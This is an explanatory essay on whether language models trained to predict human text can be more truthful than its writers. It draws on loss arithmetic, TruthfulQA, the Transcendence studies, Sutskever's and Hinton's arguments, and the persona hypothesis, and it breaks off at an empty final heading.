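# Can predicting human text make a language model more truthful than the people who wrote it?

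## How language models learn from text, and what exceeding the sources would mean

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one piece at a time, using patterns learned from a very large body of existing writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. People wrote most of the text these models learn from, and people misremember dates, pass on superstitions and copy one another's mistakes. Some researchers argue that a model trained to predict this text can still become more reliable than the people who wrote it, because predicting it well enough requires an accurate picture of the world it describes. Others reply that an accurate picture of what people believe would be enough. Judging between these views requires knowing what the training consists of and deciding what "more truthful than the sources" means.

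### Pretraining and post-training

Developers first cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the parameters to make the token that did come next more probable. This task is called next-token prediction. Pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, repeats it over trillions of tokens.

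A model fresh from pretraining, known as a base model, continues text. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to the later stages of training, stresses that it does not answer questions. Given a question, it may produce more questions, because exam papers list them one after another. Developers fix this with post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of instructions paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's responses, and training shifts it toward the ones they preferred. Developers also train the model on tasks whose results a program can check, such as sums with a known answer or code that must pass tests. The model still works by predicting the next token, and *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes fine-tuning as reshaping the same next-token probabilities. Post-training uses far less data than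 pretraining. For Olmo 3 7B, an openly documented model, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining, 150 billion of intermediate training and 45 billion of post-training, which makes post-training less than 1% of the total.

The argument that prediction can lead to truth is about pretraining, but post-training, though small, makes the evidence harder to interpret. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, note that base models can replicate factual errors in their training text, and that post-training reduces some of these errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. But the corrections made in post-training can come from human raters. When a chatbot declines to endorse a superstition, we can't tell from the answer alone whether it does so because of prediction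 or because of a rater.

Training a model to predict text also leaves open what sort of computation the model uses to do it. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* points out that a child learns addition partly because only addition predicts the teacher's next word after "three plus three is", but a person doing a sum isn't guessing anyone's next word. A model trained on prediction may do more than track word statistics, but the task doesn't guarantee that it will.

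### Loss and its floor

Pretraining improves a score called the loss. If the model gave probability $q$ to the token that came next, the loss on that token is $-\log_2 q$ bits. This is zero bits for a probability of 1, one bit for 1/2, and two bits for 1/4. The average loss over a text is the number of bits per token needed to encode the text using the model's predictions, so lower is better.

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, set out the standard way of splitting this number. Write $p(w)$ for how often human writers, at a given point in a text, continue with the word $w$, and $q(w)$ for the model's probability. Then

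$$\text{expected loss} = \sum_w p(w)\log_2\frac{1}{p(w)} \;+\; \sum_w p(w)\log_2\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

The left-hand sum is the entropy of the text. It depends only on the writers, who could have continued the text in several ways. The right-hand sum is the divergence of the model from the true distribution, also called the excess entropy. It is zero when $q$ equals $p$ and positive otherwise, and it is the only part that training can reduce.

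Most of a good model's loss is entropy. For the Chinchilla models, which DeepMind trained in 2022, Arora and Goyal quote a fitted formula with a constant term of 1.61 in natural-logarithm units, or about 2.3 bits per token, plus two terms that shrink as parameters and data grow. With 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, those two terms add up to about 0.36 bits. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) states the same division as a theorem, in which more parameters and more data reduce the excess loss but not the entropy.

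### A question that most writers get wrong

Suppose many writers in a large body of text discuss whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and 70% of them wrongly say yes. What should a model predict when it reaches the answer?

| Model's probability for the false answer | Expected loss (bits) | Excess over the entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.88 | 0 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| 10% | 2.37 | 1.49 |
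| 1% | 4.66 | 3.77 |

The best possible predictor gives the falsehood a 70% probability. A model that gives the truth 99% has more than five times the loss, because it gives at most 1% to the falsehood, which appears seven times out of ten. The loss depends only on what people wrote about knuckles and joints, not on whether it is true.

Actual models don't predict perfectly, but there is good reason to expect them to get this sort of frequency about right. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a class of questions but correct on only 60% of them. Lowering its confidence across the whole class would reduce the loss, and pretraining should make such an easy improvement. They tested models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and found that when base models answered in a word or a sentence, their confidence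 closely matched their accuracy. After reinforcement learning for instruction-following, it no longer did. These tests scored models against true answers, but on the knuckle question the same training pressure would keep a model 70% confident in something false.

The 70% is an average over all writers, and the figure can change with context. Suppose a fifth of the answers come from textbooks, which are right 90% of the time, and the rest from online forums, which are right 15% of the time, so that 30% are still right overall. A predictor that can tell a textbook from a forum will give the true answer a probability of 90% in textbooks and 15% in forums, which lowers its average loss from 0.88 bits to 0.58. Better prediction has made it more accurate in textbooks and less accurate in forums, and neither figure is obviously what the model "really" thinks.

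In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) called a false answer an "imitative falsehood" if it is likely under the training text. They contrasted this with a failure to learn, such as when the early model GPT-3 gave 14812 as the answer to 1241 × 123, which is too small by about a factor of ten. More training should fix the multiplication error but make imitative falsehoods more frequent. On their 817 questions, many of which they wrote to elicit false answers from GPT-3, larger models of that period were generally less truthful than smaller ones.

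### Three senses of exceeding the sources

A model might be more truthful than the typical writer, than every individual writer, or than the corpus as a whole. These are very different achievements, but people often treat evidence for one as if it established another.

The easiest way for a model to exceed its sources is to be more accurate than the typical writer. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, observes that the error of an average is never larger than the average of the errors. If two writers put the height of a 100-metre tower at 90 and 140 metres, they are off by 25 metres on average, while the mean of their estimates is off by 15. The mean is still less accurate than the writer who said 90, who is off by 10.

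To be right more often than any individual writer, a model has to combine what different writers say. Suppose five witnesses to an event each answer a yes-or-no question about it correctly 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that exactly three are right is 30.9%, exactly four 36.0%, and all five 16.8%, so the majority is right about 84% of the time. If all five instead copied a single account that is right 70% of the time, the majority is also right 70% of the time. The same is true if only three of them copied it, because those three always agree and form a majority.

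A model that draws its answers from the witnesses' distribution is right 70% of the time, so prediction alone doesn't reach the 84%. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that when every source is equally likely to be the one answering, a perfect predictor is the average of its sources, and its expected score never exceeds the best source's. The improvement comes from lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how answers are drawn. At temperature 1, the model produces each token with its predicted probability. Near 0, it produces the most probable token every time, which amounts to a majority vote.

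Zhang and colleagues tried this with chess, training 50-million-parameter models to predict the next move in online games, using only games by players below a certain rating. At a temperature close to 0, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players. This is probably because stronger players' moves vary less, so a vote has less scattered error to cancel. Measurements of the games support this explanation.

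A vote can also do harm. On the knuckle question, always picking the most probable answer takes a model from 70% wrong to 100% wrong. Whether writers give the same wrong answer matters more than how many of them are wrong. If the 70% were split evenly among seven different wrong answers, each would have 10%, and the true answer would win with 30%. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested almost exactly this case with invented facts and simulated experts. Each expert had only 20% of the facts right, with errors scattered at random. A model trained on data from a hundred of them answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0, but stayed near 20% at temperature 1.

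Abreu and colleagues grant that non-experts often share a misconception, in which case voting fails. But a model can still beat every individual if people write mostly about what they know. It can be right about law if lawyers wrote most of the text about it, and about ciphers if cryptographers did. It can also combine facts even if no single expert knew them all. In the researchers' test of such two-step questions, the model scored 34%, against 20% for a crude shortcut, and over 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step. Nobody had stated those answers, but the text contained all the facts needed, and they were true, so this still counts as combining what the writers knew.

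A model exceeds its sources when it is right about something that all the writers got wrong or that none of them wrote about. Whether it can work out a fact nobody wrote down depends on whether the fact is arbitrary or systematic, a distinction Kalai and Vempala (2023) draw in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. A stranger's birthday is arbitrary, so a model can't work it out from other text. The sum of two long numbers that nobody has added is systematic, and a model that has learned the rule for addition can get it right. Cunningham imagines a harder case, in which a corpus is full of astronomical observations that contain a cycle no astronomer has noticed. A model might learn to use this cycle to predict further observations.

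When every writer makes the same mistake, neither voting nor deferring to experts can correct it. The model would need another reason to reject what everyone says, for instance that the truth fits the rest of the text more simply than the error does. Abreu and colleagues exclude discovery from their framework, and Zhang and colleagues warn that cancelling errors gives no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts. The chess result therefore has no bearing on whether a model can beat the corpus.

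### What "the model knows" can mean

If a model has learned a fact missing from its sources, whether anyone would notice depends on where in the model the fact shows up.

A model may only represent the truth internally, meaning that its internal activity differs between true and false statements on a matter in a way that researchers can detect. They usually do this with a probe, a simple classifier that takes the internal activity as its input. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) used a probe on three models and about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a given book. It scored knowledge by how often a correct answer ranked above an incorrect one. The probe's rankings beat the best rankings obtainable from the models' output probabilities by a relative 40% on average. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer first even though the model never produced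 it in 1,000 attempts. However, the probe was trained on answers already marked right or wrong, so finding this knowledge in the models depended on people who already knew the correct answers.

The model may also predict text that states the fact, that is, give such text a high probability. The same model can predict a truth in one setting and a falsehood in another, because each prediction is of a particular text. Cunningham's astronomical model would answer "Where will Venus be on June the 16th?" from the accepted theory, as an astronomer of the day would. But it might complete "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be" using the cycle that the astronomers had missed.

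Finally, the model may assert the fact when someone asks. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), like many philosophers before them, hold in *Assertion and Belief* that to assert something is to vouch for one's own belief in it. A pupil who reads "It is raining" off a worksheet produces the words without vouching for anything, and a base model continuing a document seems much more like that pupil than like someone making an assertion. Philosophers still dispute whether language models can assert at all, but a weaker definition is enough here. A model asserts a statement if it gives it as its own answer to a sincere question. Lin and colleagues call an answer truthful if it avoids asserting anything false. A model that replies "No comment" to every question would be perfectly truthful by that standard, so they also measured how informative the answers were.

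Even a small model's predictions can separate real events from invented ones when its expressions of doubt do not. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a model trained only to predict the next token in classical Chinese text. Its perplexity, a measure of surprise derived from the loss, was 2.39 times as high for invented historical events as for real ones. Yet it hedged more on questions it had the knowledge to answer, because hedging in classical Chinese prose is a matter of style.

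The claim that accurate prediction forces a model to build an accurate picture of the world is only about what the model represents. The claim that knowing the facts lowers the loss is about prediction, and it can hold for some kinds of text and fail for others. The claim that a model is more truthful than the people who wrote its training text is about what the model asserts. In its strongest form, it says that the model, when asked, gives the right answer where every one of those people was wrong. A model could represent that answer and never give it, and pretraining alone doesn't supply the step from representing an answer to asserting it.

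## The argument from accurate prediction to truth

The best-known defender of the argument is Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist in 2023. In March of that year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel objected to him that a model that learns to predict what people write should at best match people. Sutskever disagreed, saying in the interview, *Ilya Sutskever* (2023), that predicting the next token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He thinks a model can't compress the statistics of text very far without learning what caused them.

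### The detective novel

Sutskever had already explained the idea with an example in Clearer Thinking's *What, if anything, do AIs understand?* (2022), a podcast episode. In his example, the text of a mystery novel stops on the last page, just before the detective names the culprit, so the next word is a name. A close reader may have narrowed it down to two or three suspects, and a model that guessed equally well must have understood a good deal of the plot. He used the example again with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4. Thompson's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023) gives the transcript.

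If any of ten characters could be the culprit and the model has no idea which, its loss on the name is $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits. If it has narrowed the field to two, the loss is 1 bit, so working out the plot that far saves 2.3 bits. The model might get some of that reduction with less reasoning, since after processing thousands of mysteries it may have learned that the first person the police arrest is rarely guilty. A really good guess would still need the clues, so the example is decent evidence that predicting a word can take reasoning. It doesn't settle whether a model could be right where the writer is wrong, because the novelist decides who the culprit is.

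Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer who ran the laboratory where Sutskever started out, makes nearly the same claim. In CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton* (2023), he says that to predict the next word "you have to understand the sentences". He gave GPT-4 a riddle as an example. The rooms of a house are white, blue or yellow, yellow paint fades to white within a year, and the owner wants every room to be white in two years. GPT-4 advised repainting the blue rooms and leaving the yellow ones as they were. This is good evidence that GPT-4 could reason about the problem, but weaker evidence that it learned to do so by predicting text, because OpenAI had also put it through post-training.

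Hinton has held some version of this view for a long time. He told R&D World that he introduced a small language model in 1985 as a theory of how people learn what words mean. In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, he says that doing auto-complete properly takes an understanding of how the world works. This goes further than his claim on CBS about sentences, because a person can understand the sentence "cracking your knuckles causes arthritis" without knowing that it is false.

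### Sutskever in November 2025

Sutskever thought there were limits to how far prediction could take a model. In 2022 he told Clearer Thinking that a GPT model scaled up without other changes would probably not beat the world chess champion, unless the internet happened to contain a lot of very good chess. In 2023 he thought a model could extrapolate from ordinary people to someone with far greater mental ability, but "not indefinitely".

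By November 2025, Sutskever was running his own company, SSI, and had become more doubtful. In Patel's second interview with him, also titled *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), he still describes pretraining data as the whole world as people project it onto text, but he says that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". He gives the example of a coding model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first when told about the second. He says that a fifteen-year-old has taken in a tiny fraction of a model's data and knows much less, but knows it more deeply. He also finds pretraining hard to reason about, because any mistake might come from a chance gap in the data, and he does not believe that a hundred times more scale would transform everything.

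*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes these remarks as undermining the case that language models will scale to general intelligence. Their bearing on truth is narrower. Sutskever questioned how well models apply what they have learned to unfamiliar cases, which a model would need to do to correct a mistake everyone makes. He did not retract the idea that text reflects the world, or that knowing about the world helps a model predict text.

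### Six premises

Sutskever and Hinton argue by example and do not lay out the steps. Written out in full, the argument has six premises:

1. Facts are among the causes of text, so knowing them improves prediction.
2. The writers' own ability does not cap the task.
3. Training on the task does produce a representation of those causes.
4. A true account is a shorter basis for prediction than a separate record of errors.
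5. Enough text depends on the facts to correct errors that writers share.
6. Developers can make what the model represents govern what it says.

Premise 1 is the modest claim that facts are among the causes of what people write. A report of a 3–1 win would have read differently if the match had ended 1–1, so a model that knew the result would predict the report better. Sutskever's own example is that models trained only on text place red closer to orange than to blue. He told Huang that such information leaks into text slowly, but that this is enough with trillions of words. Beliefs, habits and copying also affect what people write. When Patel asked where a model's insight would come from, the causes Sutskever listed were people's thoughts, feelings and ideas.

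Premise 2 is about the task of predicting text, not any actual model. Under this premise, the task is unlike copying out a teacher's answers, where a perfect copyist would have nothing left to gain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has argued that predicting text can demand more ability than writing it. Even if he is right, training may never produce an ability that the task rewards, so the argument also needs premise 3.

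Sutskever supports premise 3 with two old OpenAI experiments. In one, researchers trained a small network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and found a single unit that tracked whether the review was favourable. In the other, from 2020, networks predicted the next pixel of images. As larger versions got better at this, a probe on their internal activity got better at classifying the pictures. In both cases, a network trained only to predict its data also learned something about what produced the data. Neither case is quite what the argument needs, because whether a reviewer liked a product is a fact about the reviewer, and a photograph shows what was in front of the camera whatever anyone believed about it.

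Premise 4 is about compression. Sutskever explained his thinking in a talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, which The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning* reported and *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"* transcribes. Any predictor can serve as a compressor, and the reverse. Write $C(X)$ for the number of bits a very good compressor needs for a file $X$. Then, for two files,

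$$C(X \text{ and } Y \text{ together}) \;\le\; C(X) + C(Y)$$

and the gap between the two sides measures the structure that the files share. A table of tides and a calendar of the moon's phases would compress better together than apart, because the moon drives the tides. The ideal compressor would find the shortest computer program that outputs the data. The length of that program is the data's Kolmogorov complexity, which no algorithm can compute in general. Sutskever suggests that training a large neural network is a rough, practical search for such a program.

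Hinton describes the same process in Sana's *Geoffrey Hinton*, another podcast interview. He says models look for structure that different things share because using it to encode them is more efficient. GPT-4 could explain why a compost heap is like an atom bomb. A hotter heap produces heat faster, and more neutrons produce more neutrons faster, so the idea of a chain reaction covers both.

But common structure can be false. Two encyclopedias that copied the same mistake would also compress better together. So premise 4 must add that the truth usually takes fewer bits to store than error does. Addition is an example of how that might work. There are 8,100 ways to add one two-digit number to another. Suppose a corpus contains one answer to each, and 2% of the answers are random slips. Storing every answer separately takes about 61,000 bits. Storing the rule for addition (assumed to take 1,000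 bits) and a list of the 162 slips takes about 4,300. A model that can add therefore needs to store much less to predict this corpus, including its mistakes.

Suppose that every writer forgets to carry, so that 17 + 15 comes out as 22. The rule "add without carrying" is about as short as the real one and fits these answers without exceptions. Learning real addition would improve a model's predictions only if other text depended on it. For example, shopkeepers might record that they put 17 crates beside 15 crates, counted them all and got 32. Premise 5 is that the corpus contains enough text of this kind for the real rule to save more bits overall than it takes to store alongside the false one. Sutskever's and Hinton's examples support this premise least, since plenty of writers already knew about colours and chain reactions.

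Sutskever has said that pretraining alone does not make premise 6 true. He told Huang that a truthful assistant needs additional training, which in his account adds no new knowledge and only teaches the network what people want it to be. In HackerNoon's *An Interview with Ilya Sutskever, Co-Founder of OpenAI*, the journalist Craig Smith complains that ChatGPT credited him with awards he never won. Sutskever answers that pretrained models already know what they need to about the underlying reality, but their outputs don't fully reflect this knowledge. He saw quite a high chance that learning from human feedback would completely stop such fabrications. Models were still making things up in 2025, when Kalai and colleagues wrote about the causes.

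### A weak conclusion and a strong one

The argument has a weak conclusion, that a model can be more accurate than most writers on most questions, and a strong one, that it can be right on questions that all the writers get wrong.

Hinton's best evidence is for the weak conclusion. In an old experiment he described to Sana, he trained a network to recognise handwritten digits with half of the training labels wrong. The wrong labels stayed fixed, so the network never saw a mislabelled image with its correct label. Its error still fell to 5% or less. Hinton compares the network to a student who ignores the bad half of an adviser's advice and ends up smarter than the adviser. He concludes that neural networks can do much better than their training data.

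The arithmetic is the same as for a vote among witnesses. If the wrong labels are spread evenly over the other nine digits, half of the 7s are labelled 7 and fewer than 6% have each wrong label, so 7 is by far the most common label. If someone had labelled every 7 as a 1, the network would have learned to do the same. The 5% figure also depends on counting only the network's top answer, which has the same effect as a temperature near 0.

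Because independent errors are so much easier to remove than shared ones, the weak conclusion can make do with much less than the strong one:

| Premise | Weak conclusion | Strong conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Facts are among the causes of text | Needed | Needed |
| 2. Writers' ability does not cap the task | Needed only to get past the typical writer | Needed in full |
| 3. Training produces a representation of the causes | Needed loosely: the model must connect different writers' answers to the same question, or tell informed writers from others | Needed for the fact itself, apart from what anyone says about it |
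| 4. The true account is shorter | Needed only where errors scatter | Needed where errors follow a rule too |
| 5. Enough text corrects shared errors | Not needed | Needed |
| 6. What the model represents can govern what it says | Needed, though picking the most probable answer may be enough | Needed, and picking the most probable answer may give the shared error |

If everybody believes the falsehood, the people who rate the model's answers believe it too, and they will mark the right answer as a mistake. This is another reason premise 6 is harder to defend for the strong conclusion.

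Sutskever and Hinton may not have meant the strong conclusion. Sutskever was talking about models becoming more capable than the people in the data. Hinton comes closer when he says that models have found analogies that no person has noticed. But a new analogy adds to what people wrote and need not contradict anything they all believed. Most of what the two men said about understanding could still be true if the strong conclusion were false.

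### Why low loss is not enough

A model can have the lowest possible loss even if both of the argument's conclusions are false of it. A popular short version of the argument leaves out most of the premises and is simply that these models must know the truth because they predict text extremely well.

Suppose every question in a corpus were like the one about knuckles. The best predictor would be only as reliable as the average writer, or always wrong if it picked the most probable answer each time. So the weak conclusion fails, and further training on this corpus would not help, because the predictor would already have no excess loss.

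To test the strong conclusion, suppose that all the writers give the same wrong answer. A model that predicts this answer with certainty has zero loss on it. Moving 1% of the probability to the true answer raises the loss by about 0.014 bits, and moving 99% raises it by 6.6 bits. Training here penalizes the model for predicting the truth, though the model might still represent the truth for use elsewhere.

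Loss is also an average, and the tokens that depend on a hard fact may be a tiny part of it. At 2.3 bits per token, the total loss on a 100,000-token novel is 230,000 bits. Solving the mystery reduces that by 2.3 bits on the culprit's name, or 0.001%, and perhaps by a little more if following the plot helps predict earlier pages. A model could have an excellent average loss on detective novels without ever identifying the murderer.

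A model's loss on a text depends only on the probabilities it assigns, not on how it arrives at them. A model that stores the facts and who tends to get them wrong will have the same loss as one that stores only what each sort of writer tends to say, if both assign the same probabilities. Sutskever recognised a version of this problem. He told Clearer Thinking that understanding is a nebulous concept, while prediction is easy to measure. In the Simons talk he said it seemed like magic that training for one objective should help with another, and offered compression as the explanation. Testing whether that explanation holds for truth requires evidence other than the loss, such as what researchers find inside models and how models do on text unlike their training data.

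## The reply that a model of writers' beliefs and mistakes is enough

According to premise 1, facts are among the causes of text, so knowing them improves prediction. The reply is that facts affect what people write mainly by affecting what they believe. A model that has learned people's beliefs and typical mistakes may therefore not need the facts themselves to predict what they write.

### From fact to belief to text

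Suppose a reporter writes "the bridge is closed". The state of the bridge led the reporter to think it was closed, and this belief led to the sentence. Write $F$ for the fact, $B$ for the belief and $T$ for the text. If the only route from fact to text runs through the belief, then

$$F \rightarrow B \rightarrow T \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(T \mid B, F) = P(T \mid B)$$

The equation means that once a predictor knows what the reporter believes, learning the state of the bridge does not change its prediction. Statisticians say that the belief screens off the fact. If the reporter is mistaken and the bridge is open, the reporter will still write "closed", so a predictor that relied on the truth would do worse than one that relied on the belief.

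But a model has only text, so it must predict what the next writer believes. A fact can help with this because many people's beliefs depend on it. Say a bridge is equally likely to be open or closed, a hundred people each write a sentence saying which it is, and each independently has an 80% chance of being right. Without the fact, a predictor needs 1 bit per sentence, or 100 bits. With it, the predictor needs 0.72 bits per sentence, or 72 bits. The fact takes one bit to store and saves 28 bits.

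This preserves part of premise 1, but a predictor could save just as many bits by storing "most people say the bridge is closed", which also takes one bit. As long as most people are right, the two predictors make the same predictions. Knowing the facts saves no bits if people would have believed the same thing whatever the facts were. For example, people who think cracking your knuckles causes arthritis presumably think so because it sounds harmful, and it would sound harmful whether or not it caused arthritis.

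### The date of a flood

Suppose a hundred books mention the year a river flooded a certain town. Ninety give 1852, and the other ten give 1853, which they all copied from one old pamphlet. A model that stores both years with their frequencies gives 1852 a probability of 90% and 1853 a probability of 10%. Its total loss on the hundred dates is 46.9 bits, and no model can do better unless it can distinguish the books that follow the pamphlet from the rest.

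Adding a mark to show which year is true would take one bit of storage and wouldn't improve the predictions, because ninety of the books give 1852 and ten give 1853 whichever year is right. Counting the books doesn't settle which year is right, since the ninety may all have copied the same almanac.

The mark becomes useful if other text depends on when the flood happened. Say the town's archive has 40 bills for repairing flood damage. The builders who wrote them had no theory about the date of the flood and wrote down the current year. A model with the mark might give the marked year 95% on each bill, while a model without it might use the 90% and 10% it learned from the books.

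| Text to predict | Loss without the mark (bits) | Loss with the mark on the true year (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 dates in books | 46.9 | 46.9 |
| 40 bills, if the flood was in 1852 | 6.1 | 3.0 |
| 40 bills, if the flood was in 1853 | 132.9 | 3.0 |

The mark saves only 3 bits if most of the books are right, but 130 bits if most of them are wrong. Knowing the truth therefore helps a predictor most where the popular belief is false, provided there is other text that the truth helps to predict.

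A defender of the reply could say that the model needs no mark, because it can store one more frequency, that bills for this flood give the date 1853. This would work equally well for the bills, but the model would need a separate entry for the burial register, the school's attendance book and the letters of families who had to leave, each learned from examples of that kind. With a single mark and some general knowledge of what floods do, it could predict the dates in the burial register before it had processed any of them. Such a model has in effect separated when the flood happened from when people say it happened. Training on only the hundred books would never produce that separation.

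### Models of the people who write

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives much the same account of how a corpus is produced as the chain above. Writers have different beliefs and desires, which shape what they intend to communicate and therefore the words they write. A model gets only the words, but Andreas argues that it can partly infer the beliefs and aims behind them, and that these inferences shape its predictions. For example, to continue "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that", a model has to predict what else a person with this odd belief would think.

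Andreas demonstrated the idea with a toy encyclopedia. Some of its authors believed one set of statements, A, some believed another set, B, and some believed everything in both, including the contradictions. Each of 10,000 articles listed ten statements by a single author, without identifying the author's type. He trained a small network to predict the statements. Halfway through an article, a probe on the network's internal activity could identify the author's type with 98% accuracy. When he set the internal state to its average for A-type articles, the network produced A-type text 89% of the time.

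Nothing in the encyclopedia depended on whether A or B was true, and the network predicted it well without any record of which was true. Andreas concludes that if the writers disagree about a statement, we shouldn't expect the model as a whole to have a belief about it, and that only the writers it imitates have beliefs. This is a fair description of his network, but he built the encyclopedia without anything like the repair bills, so knowing whether A or B was true couldn't have helped the network predict the text.

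His examples from a version of GPT-3 are less one-sided. In one, a physicist named Pat watches a bowling ball and a leaf drop in a vacuum chamber, and the model writes that Pat expects them to fall at the same rate. When the prompt instead describes Pat as someone who has never seen this demonstration, the model writes that Pat expects the ball to land first, then adds that this is incorrect and explains why. The model thus distinguished Pat's belief from the physics. But textbooks often describe a misconception and then correct it, so a good model of textbook writers might have produced the same text.

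Some AI safety researchers describe a base model as a simulator, in which the network is like a set of physical laws and the characters in its text are like objects that obey them. The same network can produce an astronomer or an astrologer, and a better simulator will make the astrologer more convincing but no wiser. This fits the reply because it treats truthfulness as a property of the character, not the model. But the laws have to cover everything that shapes the text, which may include rivers and diseases as well as people. The simulator view is compatible with a model that has learned the facts and with one that hasn't.

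### TruthfulQA

The 2021 TruthfulQA benchmark gives an idea of how early models behaved after learning from both informed and misinformed writers. Lin and colleagues wrote questions that some people would answer wrongly, in 38 categories such as health, law and conspiracies. They tried questions on GPT-3 and threw out those it consistently got right, which left 437. Then they wrote another 380 without testing them. A person with internet access answered a sample of 250 and gave true answers to 94%. The largest GPT-3 model gave true answers to 20%.

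Odd phrasing might have caused some of the errors. To check this, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to make it an ordinary trivia or common-sense question. Larger models did better than smaller ones on the altered questions and worse on the originals, so phrasing is unlikely to explain most of the errors. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 predicted seven years of bad luck, while the smallest answered only "You smash a mirror."

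They also put different prompts before the questions. A "helpful" prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and a "harmful" one contained conspiracy theories and pseudoscience.

| Prompt for the largest GPT-3 | True answers | Informative answers | Both true and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| Helpful | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |
| Harmful | 12.5% | 97.7% | 10.9% |

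Andreas takes the effect of the helpful prompt as a sign that models can tell true answers from false ones, and give the true ones when the supposed writer wants to inform. But most of the improvement came from answers like "I have no comment", which count as truthful, and the share of answers that were both true and informative (last column) barely rose. The harmful prompt is better evidence for him, since GPT-3 became less accurate while remaining just as informative. The finding that larger models are less truthful needs a similar qualification, because the smallest GPT-3 gave more true answers than the largest (37% against 20%) but fewer that were both true and informative (14% against 18%).

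The trend with size did not last. By early 2022, scores on a multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA were rising slowly with size among the largest versions of InstructGPT, DeepMind's Gopher and a model from Anthropic. However, OpenAI had trained InstructGPT on human preferences, DeepMind had filtered Gopher's training text for quality, and Anthropic had trained its model to behave as though it always had a prompt asking for honesty. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA before post-training, and much better after it. Better scores therefore don't show that better prediction made models more truthful.

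Even a perfect score on TruthfulQA would be almost no evidence for the strong conclusion, that a model can be right where all the writers are wrong, because every question has a published source for its true answer. For the question about knuckles, the source is Wikipedia's list of common misconceptions, and a model can get it right by agreeing with the people who wrote that list. The questions and answers have also been online since 2021, so developers may have collected them as training text.

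### Truth as something reliable writers share

To answer like the people who correct misconceptions, a model needs a way to recognise them. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that it learns to group writers. No source is right about everything, but reliable ones tend to resemble each other in style and in many of the facts they state. A model could use these resemblances to form a "truthful persona" that covers both medical agencies and good newspapers.

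They tested this by fine-tuning Alpaca, an instruction-following model, on true answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions. On the remaining questions, its share of true answers rose from 39% to 74% according to an automatic judge, and from 32% to 58% according to human judges. Fine-tuning on false answers reduced that share to 10% or less. Learning that blood type has no influence on personality can't teach a model that one cold day isn't evidence about the climate. Plausibly, the training instead moved Alpaca from imitating one sort of writer to imitating another.

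Part of the gain may come simply from the fact that the right answer to a TruthfulQA question is often "no", as Joshi and colleagues mention. On 83 questions about misconceptions from another benchmark, training on true answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error. Training on false answers still lowered it to 31%.

Their second experiment used invented arithmetic. Each operator had two possible meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and the researchers picked one at random to count as true. Simulated agents wrote equations, and a small network learned to predict them. In one version, some agents mostly used the true meaning for every operator. In the other, each agent was truthful about some operators and untruthful about others. The network then had to predict how certain agents would use an operator it had never seen them use.

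When the training data included a group of generally truthful agents, the network predicted that a new agent who had been truthful so far would stay truthful. Without such a group, it predicted that even the most truthful agent would use the false meaning, because the agent most like it in the training data had done so.

The network had learned which agents agree with one another. The researchers chose which meanings to label "true", and those labels were not in the training data. If they had swapped the labels afterwards, the same network would have had an "untruthful persona" instead of a truthful one. The experiment is therefore a very clear case of a model separating "true" from "false" with no facts to rely on.

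Probes could read both the true and the false result from the network's internal activity just before it answered, whichever type of agent it was predicting. They read both much more accurately than an unrelated result, so the network seems to have computed both answers and then picked one. If large models do this too, it would help explain why fine-tuning on only a fifth of the training questions worked as well as using all of them, since the model would not have to learn any new answers.

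The persona hypothesis supports the weak conclusion because it explains how a model could be more accurate than the typical writer, as long as falsehoods cluster in particular writers or documents. But Joshi and colleagues point out that, under their hypothesis, a model could not extend its truthfulness to a context where the training data contains no true statements, so the hypothesis does not support the strong conclusion.

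### Whether tracking the truth pays

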